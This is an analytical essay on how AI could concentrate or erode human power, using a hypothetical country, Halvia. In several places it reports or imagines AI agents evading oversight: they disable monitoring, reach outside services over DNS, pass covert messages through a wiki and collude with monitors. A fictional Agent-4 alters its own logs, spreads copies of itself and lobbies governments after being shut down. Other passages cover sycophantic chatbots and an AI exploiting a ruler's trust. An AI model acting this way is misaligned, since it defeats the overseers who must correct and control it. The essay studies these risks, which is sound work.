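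Some of what these texts describe has since happened. A year after his essay, Kokotajlo was still unsure whether chatbots would ever become a big deal. AI systems now monitor other AI systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, much as Christiano expected. *AI 2027* set Agent-4's arrival in September 2027. By August 2026, according to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's model Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task while people supervise. People still set the overall direction and made the most consequential decisions, which is well short of the loss of authority that Christiano described.

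### Telling a loyal AI from an exploiting one

A loyal AI would promote Kastner's CEO, help remove his rivals and pass its goals on to its successor. An AI that was exploiting him would do the same for as long as it needed him.

Good behaviour therefore tells him very little. His odds that the AI is loyal change according to this rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this behaviour if loyal ÷ chance of this behaviour if exploiting)

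Suppose a ruler starts out 70% confident that the AI is loyal. If an exploiting AI would obey just as reliably as a loyal one, he would still be 70% confident after ten years of perfect service. If an exploiting AI had a 1% chance each month of making a visible mistake, two years without one would raise his confidence only to about 75%.

The CEO could test the AI by staging an opportunity for it to betray him, but it might recognise the test. He would also find it difficult to get help. An honest company can ask outside auditors to look for hidden goals, but if he did so, they might find the secret loyalty he had planted.

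The AI Futures Project concludes that anyone attempting such a plot may need to be "unreasonably confident" that the AI is loyal, and that this might deter people from trying. Someone with a comfortable position to lose might give up the idea, but someone desperate for power might accept a 90% risk of an AI takeover for a 10% chance of ruling the world. The risk of disloyalty also does little to deter Halvia's president, who wants longer terms and probably doesn't think of a feed as something that could turn on him.

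### What developers and evaluators reported in 2026

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe simulated high-stakes scenarios in which leading models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to shape later outcomes. Mislabelling is the closest of these to hidden steering, because a false label can mislead everyone who later relies on the record. The experiments show that models can behave this way, but they don't measure how often models do so in ordinary use.

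Pistillo and colleagues report real incidents in which misaligned AI agents tried to hack government websites and outside companies, and in which OpenAI's agents launched deployments with monitoring disabled. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, an agent used DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. A monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the run until 2.5 hours after that.

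Agents may also communicate with each other without permission. Pistillo and colleagues cite a *Fortune* report that OpenAI's agents secretly used a German wiki as a message board. Such messages could help agents coordinate, but they are not evidence that copies of a model always act alike. Anthropic reports that teams of AI agents find more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do, which is a reason not to assume that a safe model will stay safe when many copies work together.

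The incidents that Pistillo and colleagues cite are mostly intrusions, escapes and covert messages. None is a documented campaign by an AI to steer the public for its own ends. Such a campaign would require an AI to pursue a political aim for months, probably across several channels, and these incidents are not evidence that current models do that.

Developers also cannot rule out hidden goals by testing. Standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish models in normal use from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned, including one called Hacker-Opus. Passing these evaluations is therefore weak evidence that a model is aligned, but this does not show that the models in normal use are misaligned.

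### Would rival models expose it?

One objection is that rival companies' models could expose a misaligned AI, as they threatened to expose the plot of Kastner's CEO. The objection's strength depends partly on how independent the models are. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch, or even collude with them.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores this objection in a story where two strong American competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain. The US president orders Agent-4 and a rival model, Elara-3, to test each other. Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident, correctly, that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has already altered its own logs, and it draws attention to Elara-3's most suspicious behaviour. Human experts find the results ambiguous but think Agent-4 is more likely than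 not misaligned, and the president orders a shutdown.

The rival has succeeded within the United States, but Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. Agent-4 later spreads across public websites and contacts political leaders in several dozen countries one by one. It tells them that the United States shut it down because it refused to be a tool of American dominance. Many of these governments fear being left behind and have no comparable model of their own.

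The story is fiction, so it shows how rivalry could fail to contain an AI but not how likely that is. For a rival's warning to work, the people judging it must understand the evidence, and someone must be able to act wherever the accused model is running. A small country like Halvia that bought its AI abroad might lack the necessary experts.

Rivals could more easily expose steering of the public than steering of a ruler. Another company's model could detect a slant by comparing what Halvia's feed promotes with what people actually post, even without information about the AI's goals. It could not check private advice to the president unless he asked it for a second opinion.

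## The view that automation frees institutions from the public without any plan

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that large institutions serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and audiences. If AI can fill those roles more cheaply, institutions can prosper while the public loses influence over them. This could happen without anyone planning it and, unlike secret control by a ruler or an AI, would leave nothing hidden for a rival to discover.

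Some of the public's hold on institutions is deliberate, as when people vote, strike or boycott a company, but much of it is not. A government that wants a productive workforce has a reason to run good schools even if no parent ever writes to a minister. Kulveit and colleagues call this implicit alignment. They think it may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because no society has yet had to do without it.

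### The economy, culture and the state

Pay for work has made up about 60% of American GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. The figures overlap because people spend what they earn. In the paper's example, farmers, logistics workers and baristas supply a cup of coffee because they want the money, and the customer can buy it because she has a job too. If AI replaced most of this labour, most money would no longer go to workers, and firms would have less reason to make what former workers want.

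No firm has to want this outcome. A firm that requires human approval for every purchase will be slower than a rival that doesn't. Employing people also brings payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules that mostly don't apply to AI systems. Students who expect a profession to disappear stop training for it, which leaves employers with even less choice. In a simplified model in the paper, wages grow for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising pay in the early years would therefore not refute the argument, which also makes it harder to test.

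Culture has also depended on people, because until now an idea could spread only if people repeated it. An ideology that ruined its followers therefore tended to die out with them. That limit weakens once AI systems also write, recommend and read. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models can now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI systems reproduce it easily.

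Governments need citizens to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials. The paper attributes much of the growth of public education and political rights to this need, and mentions South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education, and democracy followed two generations later. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and clerks can use their discretion when a rule would be cruel. The Forethought report on coups describes the risk that a leader will replace such people to escape their judgement, whereas in the paper's account each ministry replaces them to save money, and their judgement disappears as a side effect.

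The economy, culture and the state influence each other, so each can correct problems in the others or spread its own. Voters could tax AI firms, for instance, or public anger could shame them, but the firms could also use their profits to shape government policy and public attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades. A remedy can also create a new dependence. Suppose Halvia pays a monthly income to everyone who has lost a job to AI. This relieves poverty, but people who used to fund the government now live on its money, and a minister who wants them quiet can threaten to stop the payments.

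Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this process. They support their argument with history but do not measure how much of institutions' good behaviour comes from needing people. Laws, habits and officials' own consciences probably account for some of it, and these would not disappear when workers are replaced.

A loss of influence can also be temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates people's effective influence on a scale from 0 to 1, and treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. By that definition, a country that automated its tax office would still be far from permanent disempowerment if it could rehire the staff.

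### What oil states suggest

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that governments invest in people largely because doing so raises revenue. Educated workers, for example, earn more and so pay more tax. A state funded by oil has less reason to build schools, because its revenue doesn't depend on what workers earn. Drago and Laine expect governments funded by taxes on AI companies to have an even stronger incentive of this kind, since oil runs out and AI keeps improving.

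They also suggest watching where government revenue comes from to tell whether this is happening. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

Smith and Waldner write in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that a large body of scholarship argues that oil makes autocracy, weak institutions, civil conflict and slow growth more likely. A 2017 Carnegie Endowment analysis adds that oil is the easiest industry to tax and that its high initial costs encourage state ownership. Advanced AI has similarly high initial costs, so a government may end up with a handful of very large taxpayers.

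Oil does not have the same effect everywhere. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *Position* (2026), a paper supporting a "token tax" on AI, therefore overstates the case in claiming that most citizens of states such as Oman live in abject poverty.

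Eibl and Hertog explain generous welfare in such autocracies by the rulers' fear of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and cheap drones could remove that fear. They put more hope in democracy, citing research that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but fairly democratic ones escaped the harm. Norway is their main example of a country that did well, and they also discuss Congo. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that the two countries differ in too many other ways to show that good institutions made the difference. This criticism is fair, and it applies to most arguments based on a few countries.

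### Halvia's revenue before and after automation

Suppose Halvia taxes wages at 30% and the profits of automated firms at 25%. The figures below are invented and leave out other taxes.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 100 billion | 20 billion |
| Profits of automated firms | 20 billion | 160 billion |
| Tax on wages | 30 billion | 6 billion |
| Tax on automated firms | 5 billion | 40 billion |
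| Total revenue | 35 billion | 46 billion |
| Tax lost in a three-month general strike | 7.5 billion (21% of revenue) | 1.5 billion (3% of revenue) |

The government is richer after automation and could afford to treat people better. But a strike that would once have cost the treasury a fifth of its money now costs it about as much as a bad harvest, because the automated firms keep running. If the president loses interest in what Halvians want, they have less to threaten him with.

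Automation also changes the government's return on spending. Suppose a training programme costs 1 billion a year and raises wages by 5%. Before automation, it brings in an extra 1.5 billion in tax, so even a finance minister who cares only about the budget will pay for it. After automation, it brings in only 0.3 billion, so the minister needs a reason other than the budget to fund it.

The result depends on whether Halvia can tax the firms. An oil field can't move abroad, but a company that sells AI services can report its profits in another country. If all the automated firms did so, Halvia's revenue would fall to 6 billion, all of it from taxes on wages, and a poor government would need its remaining workers more than ever. The comparison with oil therefore fits the few countries that are home to the largest AI companies better than it fits the countries that buy their services.

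### Why automation may favour large organisations

Automated institutions could free themselves from the public and still be small and numerous. One reason to expect large ones is that they can spread development costs over more users. Suppose a chatbot costs $1 billion to develop and $1 per user to run each year. In the first year, a company with a million users spends $1,001 per user, while a company with 100 million users spends $11. The larger company also collects more data, which it can use to improve the product and attract more users.

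Big organisations have always had some advantages of this kind, but they have also had trouble knowing what was happening locally. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people and much of it is hard to put into words. Head office doesn't know, for example, which of a shopkeeper's customers like peppermint ice cream. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this obstacle by turning local knowledge into data that a company can copy and send, and by letting head office take in far more of that data than any human manager could.

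Their model has a headquarters and a number of local managers, who might run cafés in a chain. If only the manager can know the neighbourhood's tastes, it is more efficient for her to own the café, since she then gains more from learning them. Once software can pass on what she knows, headquarters can use it directly. If the cafés are alike, central ownership is certain to be more efficient when

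λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

Here *N* is the number of cafés and *K* is the number that headquarters can keep track of. Coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ (lambda), and α (alpha) is the share of the uncoordinated value that she could achieve alone. Suppose there are five cafés and α is 0.4. If headquarters can keep track of only two of them, λ has to exceed 4. If AI lets it keep track of all five, λ only has to exceed 1.6. Central ownership can also do better below these thresholds, but the model does not guarantee it.

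Some companies centralised decisions in this way long before modern AI. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to schedule when each shop mixed dough and handed out free samples. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each shop stocked. Between 1977 and 2007, the share of American retail sales and employment held by single-shop businesses fell from about half to about a third. Chains also had other advantages, such as buying in bulk, so this history is only weak evidence of how far AI will centralise decisions.

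Centralised business decisions also matter for politics. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (2021) warns that centralising information makes it easier to centralise authority, which can lead to corruption or even totalitarianism. A company that tracks every café in Halvia would also know which ones host opposition meetings.

The economist Avi Goldfarb thinks the model could work in the opposite direction, with AI passing head offices' knowledge of areas such as marketing and supply chains to small firms. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, he writes that an independent restaurant could then forecast demand as well as a chain does. He expects AI to spread widely, as personal computers and mobile phones did, and notes that 40% of American adults under 65 already used generative AI by late 2024. Competition between models would limit what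 any one developer could do, and open models, which anybody can download and run, would limit it further.

Goldfarb answers the worry about small businesses better than the worry about channels. He mentions Shopify and Amazon's marketplace, where a central platform provides the tools and thousands of sellers make their own decisions. A Halvian restaurant owner might run her business as she likes and still get all her advice from the country's one popular chatbot. An open model on her own computer would protect her more, because no company could change it without her knowledge. Competition may also speed up the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, since it pushes firms to replace people.

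### Influence that nobody chose

An automated institution can shape beliefs even if nobody in it has any view about what people should believe. Suppose the company behind Halvia's chatbot tests a small change every week and keeps whichever version loses fewer subscribers. The staff who approve the changes see only charts of cancelled subscriptions. People like to hear that they are right, so each winning version is 1% more likely than the last to agree with the user. If the chatbot agreed half the time in January, it would agree 84% of the time a year later, after 52 changes.

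This counts as hidden influence under the disclosure test, and the company is the principal, even though nobody decided to reinforce Halvians' existing opinions.

The effects of several such systems can also combine. Suppose a Halvian newspaper uses software to choose the topics that best keep readers. Articles about tax law make people leave, so the paper publishes fewer of them. The chatbot, which searches the news for its answers, then provides little information about a new tax bill, and the software that summarises public concerns for the finance minister detects no interest in it. The bill passes without debate. Each system did what its owner bought it to do, and the firms that the bill favours never had to lobby for it.

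*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar process inside government. Channels amplify whatever causes outrage, which makes public debate look like a waste of time. Officials then hand more decisions to AI, people lose practice in making them, and eventually nobody can challenge the results. The paper presents this as a theory of a future around 2049, so it is not evidence that governments behave this way now.

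People can lose power without any AI gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, Halvians who want a debate about the tax bill and can't get one have lost some control, even though the software involved has no goals beyond keeping readers and writing summaries. The paper notes that AI far below superhuman level can cause such losses, and that people have long lost control in similar ways. This makes the worry more credible but less dramatic, because societies have also recovered from many such losses.

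*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a formal measure for one person who takes advice from an AI:

disempowerment = what she could have achieved alone − what she can now expect to achieve

Both terms use a person's original wants as the standard. Suppose a shopkeeper could have reached 60 points on some scale by herself. With a good AI adviser she reaches 75, so her disempowerment is −15, which is a gain. Some years later she has forgotten how to do her own accounts and the advice has become worse, so she can expect only 50 and her disempowerment is +10. The paper leaves for later the case in which the adviser changes what she wants, which may be the most important case for a feed or chatbot.

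Individual losses could also add up to a loss for society. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies real conversations with chatbots, considers teams of people and AI whose work no longer reflects the values people would have expressed working alone. If those teams are also faster and cheaper, they will win contracts, and a growing share of important work will reflect less of what people value.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes mostly critical of the idea, describes how customers might drive this. In its scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and hundreds of other firms adapt their models for sale. Most people prefer an AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks, so companies sell more of those. People who insist on the truth can still buy a truthful AI, but they tend to use AI less and gradually fall behind everyone else. The author found this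 version more convincing than expected.

### Whether ownership and votes would be enough

The same essay argues that people could lose their wages without losing economic power. If machines earn no wages, all the income goes to their owners, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax more than half and give the money to people. Suppose pension funds owned 30% of Halvia's automated firms. Their share of the profits after tax would be 36 billion, or 3,600 for each of the ten million citizens. That is substantial, though well below the 10,000 per person that Halvians earned in wages before automation.

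Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that owning capital did not keep the landed aristocracy in power. Before the Industrial Revolution, the aristocracy owned almost everything of value and controlled politics, but within 100 to 200 years it had become a minor force. Pension funds could lose out in the same way if they hold shares in established companies while the new wealth goes to firms that aren't yet on the stock market. Shares also bring influence only if somebody votes them with the owner's interests in mind. If a pension fund leaves the voting to a bank's software, as some of JPMorgan's clients may now do in effect, its members receive an income but have little say in how the companies are run.

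Taxes could spread the gains more widely. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on companies run by AI, suggests that taxing AI systems might do less economic damage than taxing people, who may work less if they keep less of their pay. But the gains will spread only if the government is willing to share the money. *Position* therefore argues for passing a token tax early, while governments still depend on their citizens.

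The right to vote does not depend on having a job. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies compete for their support, which is probably the best everyday evidence against the idea that governments look after only the economically useful. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections could continue, but they expect politicians to rely on AI advice about which laws to pass and how to write them, until voters choose between candidates who decide very little. Whether that happens depends on what voters can find out. If Halvians learn about the tax bill in time, they can vote against the minister, whatever share of the revenue they provide.

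*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different objection, that somebody would surely stay in charge. If developers had solved alignment, presidents and the heads of AI companies would have truthful AI advisers, and these leaders are few enough to reach an agreement. The author therefore guesses that everyone losing power to well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a misalignment catastrophe. On this reading, drift would more likely produce a governing elite than replace one. Its members would gain power without having to plot, simply by owning the right companies or holding the right offices when everyone else lost their bargaining power.

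The essay also says that a gradual problem should leave time for a response, with powerful AI to help. That is reasonable if people notice the problem. But the tax bill in Halvia passed because the systems that should have warned people about it had stopped covering the subject.

### Whether losing relative power is bad

Matthew Barnett questions whether people should try to prevent this. In his 2025 essay *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, he distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind, in which humanity's share of wealth and influence shrinks but nobody robs or attacks people. He and Millidge draw opposite conclusions from the history of the aristocracy. In Barnett's account, aristocrats lost their dominance, but many invested in industry and lived better than before, and most of the new wealth did not come at their expense.

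Barnett also argues on moral grounds that it would be wrong to deny advanced AI systems freedom only because they are not biological, since he thinks they will probably have complex preferences and perhaps experiences. He compares them to grown children, whom parents do not expect to control forever, even though the children may become more influential than their parents. He accepts that caution is sensible for now, because nobody has much experience of how such systems behave.

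A commenter on the essay asked how independent AI systems would become rich. Industrial workers and entrepreneurs overtook the aristocracy by earning money, but companies could copy AI workers so cheaply that the AI workers' wages would stay near the cost of running them. If so, the wealth would go to the owners of the machines, and Barnett's moral argument would not justify the public's loss.

His comparison also assumes that the law keeps protecting people who have lost their influence. Aristocrats could enjoy their investments because courts still enforced their property rights. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a state that no longer needs its citizens would keep enforcing theirs.

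## The view that hidden steering would be weak or would fail

Sceptics doubt that owning a feed or a chatbot gives anyone much power over what people think and do, even if they accept that a few organisations own the main channels. Some base their arguments on how people take in information, and others on how markets, chatbots or governments work, so a reply to one argument may not answer the others.

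### Why people are hard to persuade

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, argue that people who feared AI would upend elections had overestimated how well mass persuasion works in general. The 2024 US elections cost more than $15 billion, yet the field experiments Simon and Altay cite found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, little or no effect on votes. Commercial advertising is also weak, as a firm that spends 10% more on it can expect about 1.2% more sales in the short term.

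Voters already have opinions when a campaign reaches them. Many form a party loyalty early in life and judge new information by it. People also tend to trust their own experience and intuitions over what others tell them, even when they have no reason to think they are better judges. A meta-analysis of more than 194,000 people in 40 countries found that participants were good at spotting false news and more inclined to doubt true stories than to believe false ones. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, whose work Simon and Altay draw on, argues that mass persuasion mostly fails when it goes against what people want or value. For example, raising the price of cigarettes does more than urging smokers to quit.

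In experiments, repeating a claim usually makes people more likely to believe it, but not when they distrust the source. Repeated exposure to false statements by Donald Trump made Republicans more likely to believe them and Democrats less likely.

This is hard to apply to hidden influence because people can only discount a source they know about. A Halvian who asks about the referendum sees the chatbot that helps her with recipes and tax forms, with no sign of the president's office. Simon and Altay accept that mass persuasion can work when people trust their sources and the sources agree, as when almost everyone accepted that Queen Elizabeth II had died. They would add that facts alone rarely change votes. Fact-checking, for instance, corrects false beliefs but has a negligible effect on how people feel about a candidate.

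Resistance to persuasion also doesn't protect viewers from omissions, because they can't discount a story they never see. Montesinos paid Peru's television channels in large part to keep stories off the air.

If this argument is right about how stubborn people are, neither a governing elite nor a misaligned AI could win many votes by slanting what the public reads. The argument applies less to an AI that advises a president, because he may have no settled opinion on most of the choices it presents. It applies hardly at all to drift, which does not require anyone to change their mind. Simon and Altay also limit their claims to broadly democratic countries, where voters can usually hear the other side.

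A trusted channel with an undisclosed slant would refute the argument if it changed votes and the change lasted. The change could be small. If 49.5% of Halvians intended to vote Yes, one voter in a hundred switching from No to Yes would decide the referendum.

### What a slant costs its owner

Users who dislike a slanted service can leave it. Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, argues that AI companies therefore have a commercial reason to avoid partisanship. In *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, Roper (2026) quotes him as saying that companies hope to make huge profits from selling "expert-level intelligence", and that partisan or misleading answers would work against this. False answers also bring legal and reputational risks.

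Business customers may strengthen the incentive. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, points out that AI companies build their models primarily for customers such as lawyers and investment bankers, who need them to be accurate. A reader commenting on Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) similarly argued that censorship would make chatbots less useful and annoy more people.

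How much a slant costs depends on how many users notice it:

yearly loss = users × share who notice × share of those who leave × yearly profit per user

Suppose Halvia's chatbot has 6 million users and earns 20 a year from each. If 5% notice that its answers on the referendum are slanted and half of those leave, the owner loses 3 million a year. The president values another term at 100 million, so he could easily compensate the owner. If a newspaper exposes the arrangement and a third of all users leave, the owner loses 40 million a year, and within three years the losses exceed what the term is worth to the president.

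Market discipline therefore works mainly when somebody exposes the slant. Without exposure, a lawyer whose chatbot is accurate about contracts has no reason to cancel her subscription, even if the chatbot puts political stability first when a neighbour asks about the referendum. Competing AI systems could help more people notice the slant. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) suggests that citizens could have AI agents check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements, which currently takes time and expertise. The same agents could compare one chatbot's answers with another's.

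Users also need other models they can switch to. An essay from the ACLU, the American civil liberties organisation, describes the worst case as a world in which one or a handful of entities control the language models that everyone uses. Roper thinks the models' owners have even less interest than media companies in challenging the powerful, so competition between them may not produce much criticism of a government.

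Where users notice the steering and can leave, this is a good argument that a governing elite would fail if it needed the help of profit-seeking companies. It also applies to a misaligned AI that steers the public, since a company that is losing customers has a reason to find out why. It doesn't apply to the president's private adviser, which has only one user. Drift also becomes more likely, because customers who leave when they hear unwelcome truths reward the chatbots that flatter them. The argument would be much weaker if a service kept nearly all its users after its political slant became widely known.

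### Whether chatbots pull people towards the middle

In an essay of March 2026, Williams goes further and argues that social media gave influence to popular views that experts and established institutions had kept out, and that chatbots are giving influence back to the experts. He calls this "technocratising". The Ukrainian site Hvylya summarises his reasons in *Anti-Social Media*. A chatbot can answer each person's question, can keep answering follow-up questions and doesn't talk down to people as human experts sometimes do. Williams expects only an effect "at the margin", and thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would do much more to reduce right-wing populism.

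Matthews reaches a similar conclusion in *Pro-social media* by comparing chatbots with earlier media. The printing press and social media gave people increasingly varied accounts of the world, which drove their views apart. Chatbots may bring views together, because they learn from very similar text and behave much the same way for everyone until a user supplies context.

Matthews's main example is Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI. After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, people on X asked Grok whether she had been trying to run him over. Grok said she had not, which displeased many conservatives. Matthews takes this as a sign that a model does not simply acquire its owner's politics. But this is one case, and he also mentions that Grok once called itself "MechaHitler".

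John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* tried to estimate the effect in a column published on 28 March 2026. James Rosen-Birch describes the method in a critical article for UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch used language models to simulate users. He gave half of them political views based on survey data and gave the other half none, then had them discuss political subjects with the leading chatbots. To estimate where each user would end up, he took a weighted average:

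new position = 0.8 × user's first position + 0.2 × position in the chatbot's reply

He concluded that chatbots nudge people towards moderate positions closer to those of experts. He classed ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek as centre-left and Grok as centre-right.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0 is far left, 10 is far right and a chatbot's replies are always at 4.5. A user at 9 moves to 8.1 and a user at 1 moves to 1.7, so the gap between them shrinks from 8 to 6.4. Under this formula, any chatbot that gives everyone the same answer shrinks every gap by a fifth, whatever the answer is. Burn-Murdoch chose the one-fifth figure himself, so the simulation could not show how far chatbots move people. It could show where chatbots' replies fall when users disagree with them, which is still useful because nobody would have moved if the chatbots had agreed with every user.

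Rosen-Birch objects to the 20% weight, which Burn-Murdoch based on a study in *Science*. That study measured chatbots instructed to persuade people, so its results don't show how far ordinary conversations move people. Nobody has established that a language model playing a user changes its position as a person would. Rosen-Birch also claims that chatbots tell people what they want to hear, and that this undermines the whole idea of convergence. Matthews partly shares this worry. He guesses that the problem affects a minority of users after long conversations, and that the prospect of large payouts to people harmed this way is pushing companies to correct it.

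An audit could test whether chatbots tell different people different things. *AI Pandering* (2026), a preprint, describes one in which language models adopt various political personas and talk to ChatGPT and Grok. If chatbots consistently gave left-wing and right-wing users different accounts of the same events, the case for moderation would fail.

Even if chatbots moderate opinion, whoever sets their answers chooses the position that users move toward. Suppose the owner in the example moves the chatbot's replies from 4.5 to 7. The user who starts at 9 now ends at 8.6, and the user who starts at 1 ends at 2.2. The gap between them still shrinks to 6.4, but both end half a point further to the right than they would have with the original replies.

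American television once had a similar effect. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time were showing the news on one of three networks. Matthews says this gave Americans a shared sense of reality, but also a "limited and slanted consensus". In 1961 the head of CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses. Most viewers had only two other networks to turn to, which took much the same approach.

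Some people object to chatbots pulling users towards expert views at all. Hvylya's *LLMs as New Intelligence Bureaus* reports that Williams compares chatbots to the expert bureaus proposed by the journalist Walter Lippmann, which would assemble facts and explain them to citizens and policymakers. Lippmann had the openly elitist aim of putting "the public in its place". A commenter on Language Log complained that chatbots are "distinctly not on the side of climate scepticism" and give minority views only to people who ask for them.

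Experts have strong evidence on climate change, but expertise cannot settle how many immigrants a country should admit or how long a president's term should be. A chatbot could pull people towards the views of educated people on those questions too. This influence need not be hidden, since a chatbot that said it was reporting the majority view among economists would pass the disclosure test.

If chatbots moved people towards expert opinion whatever their owners wanted, a governing elite would lose one of its main channels of influence, though it would still have feeds and payment networks. An owner who changed a chatbot's politics and kept them changed would refute this version of the argument. Even if the argument held, it would not rule out the other two views. A misaligned AI could give moderate answers for as long as that was useful to it. And if companies had made a country's politics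 more moderate only because they wanted to sell accurate software to lawyers, that change would itself be a case of drift.

### The factor of ten

Public opinion is only one source of power, and a ruler who can keep his opponents from voting has less need to persuade them. Simon and Altay argue that politicians' own willingness to lie and break norms mattered much more than AI in recent elections. They see disenfranchisement, the intimidation of election officials and attacks on journalists as more pressing threats.

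The reader who commented on Kastner's scenario estimated that subtle manipulation could multiply the odds of an outcome by ten at most. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the effect on that chance depends heavily on the starting odds.

| Chance without steering | Odds without steering | Odds multiplied by ten | Chance with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
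| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 10 to 999 | 1% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 10 to 99 | 9% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 10 to 9 | 53% |
| 45% | 9 to 11 | 90 to 11 | 89% |

The reader thought the head of an AI company would have a tiny chance of becoming dictator without secretly loyal AI, as in the top row. Ten times that chance is still small, though perhaps not small enough to ignore when the outcome is a dictatorship. The reader also said that a 10% chance without a secret loyalty would be alarming enough by itself. The AI Futures Project's guesses of 2% to 20% can't be the starting point here, because they already include takeovers that use secretly loyal AI.

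The bottom row is closer to Halvia, where the president has a 45% chance of winning his referendum without help. Steering that multiplied his odds by ten would make him very likely to win, and even a factor of 1.5 would make him the favourite, at 55%. So the argument applies to a CEO who starts with almost no chance of ruling a country, but not to a president who needs a little help in a close vote.

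The reader later narrowed the guess to weaker systems. *AI 2027*, on which Kastner's story builds, describes Agent-5 as "wildly superhuman" at politics, and the reader agreed that a system like that would probably succeed. Someone else replied that millions of copies working together could succeed without superhuman skill.

Another commenter noted that plenty of research covers nudging large groups of people, but saw no evidence that AI could get particular individuals to do particular things. A takeover would need generals, ministers or judges to act at the right moment. The lack of evidence also weakens the view that a misaligned AI could steer rulers, since that view relies on influencing a few people precisely. Much of the doubt would go away if there were evidence that AI advisers had repeatedly led officials to make specific decisions they would otherwise have rejected.

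### How quickly institutions adopt AI

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that AI will transform economies and societies over decades, as earlier technologies did. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, separates the invention of a method from the products built with it, their early adoption and the later adaptation to them. He stresses that there is a big gap between a method, such as a language model, and a product, such as an AI code editor, and that tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful.

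In *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, Mounk illustrates the argument with book translation. AI may in theory be able to translate any text, but he says almost no publisher has started using it for this because of the many practical obstacles. Williams, his interviewee, rejects the label "normal" and expects a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution in much less time.

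Slow adoption would help most against drift. If Halvia's ministries took thirty years to automate their work, voters and courts would have time to notice the changes and object. Slow adoption would also rule out the timetable in Kastner's story, where one AI system is in use throughout the economy within about a year and a half. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea of AI as an agent that determines its own future. If they are right, that would undercut the fear of a misaligned AI, but their approach starts from this view, and people who hold the fear would dispute it.

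Some British institutions have adopted AI faster than the argument would suggest. Dunn (2026) reports in *The silent coup* that an act of parliament already contains text written by a language model, and that the officials who knew decided not to make this public. Officials also use AI to draft emails and summarise ministers' briefings, and the Bank of England uses machine learning to inform its interest rate decisions.

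Most of Dunn's interviewees asked him not to name them, so parts of his account will be hard to check. The uses of AI he describes are also fairly easy to reverse. But a minister who reads an AI's summary of a briefing can already be misled by what it leaves out, even if the ministry takes another twenty years to reorganise.

The public has adopted chatbots quickly. Kotran cites an OpenAI figure of more than 1.2 billion weekly users about four years after ChatGPT opened to the public, and a survey in which a quarter of American adults used chatbots daily. Steering a chatbot's answers requires only that people read them, so slow-moving ministries would not hold up Halvia's president. The ACLU essay argues that a few companies controlling the models would have enormous power even if the technology improved only gradually or stopped improving.

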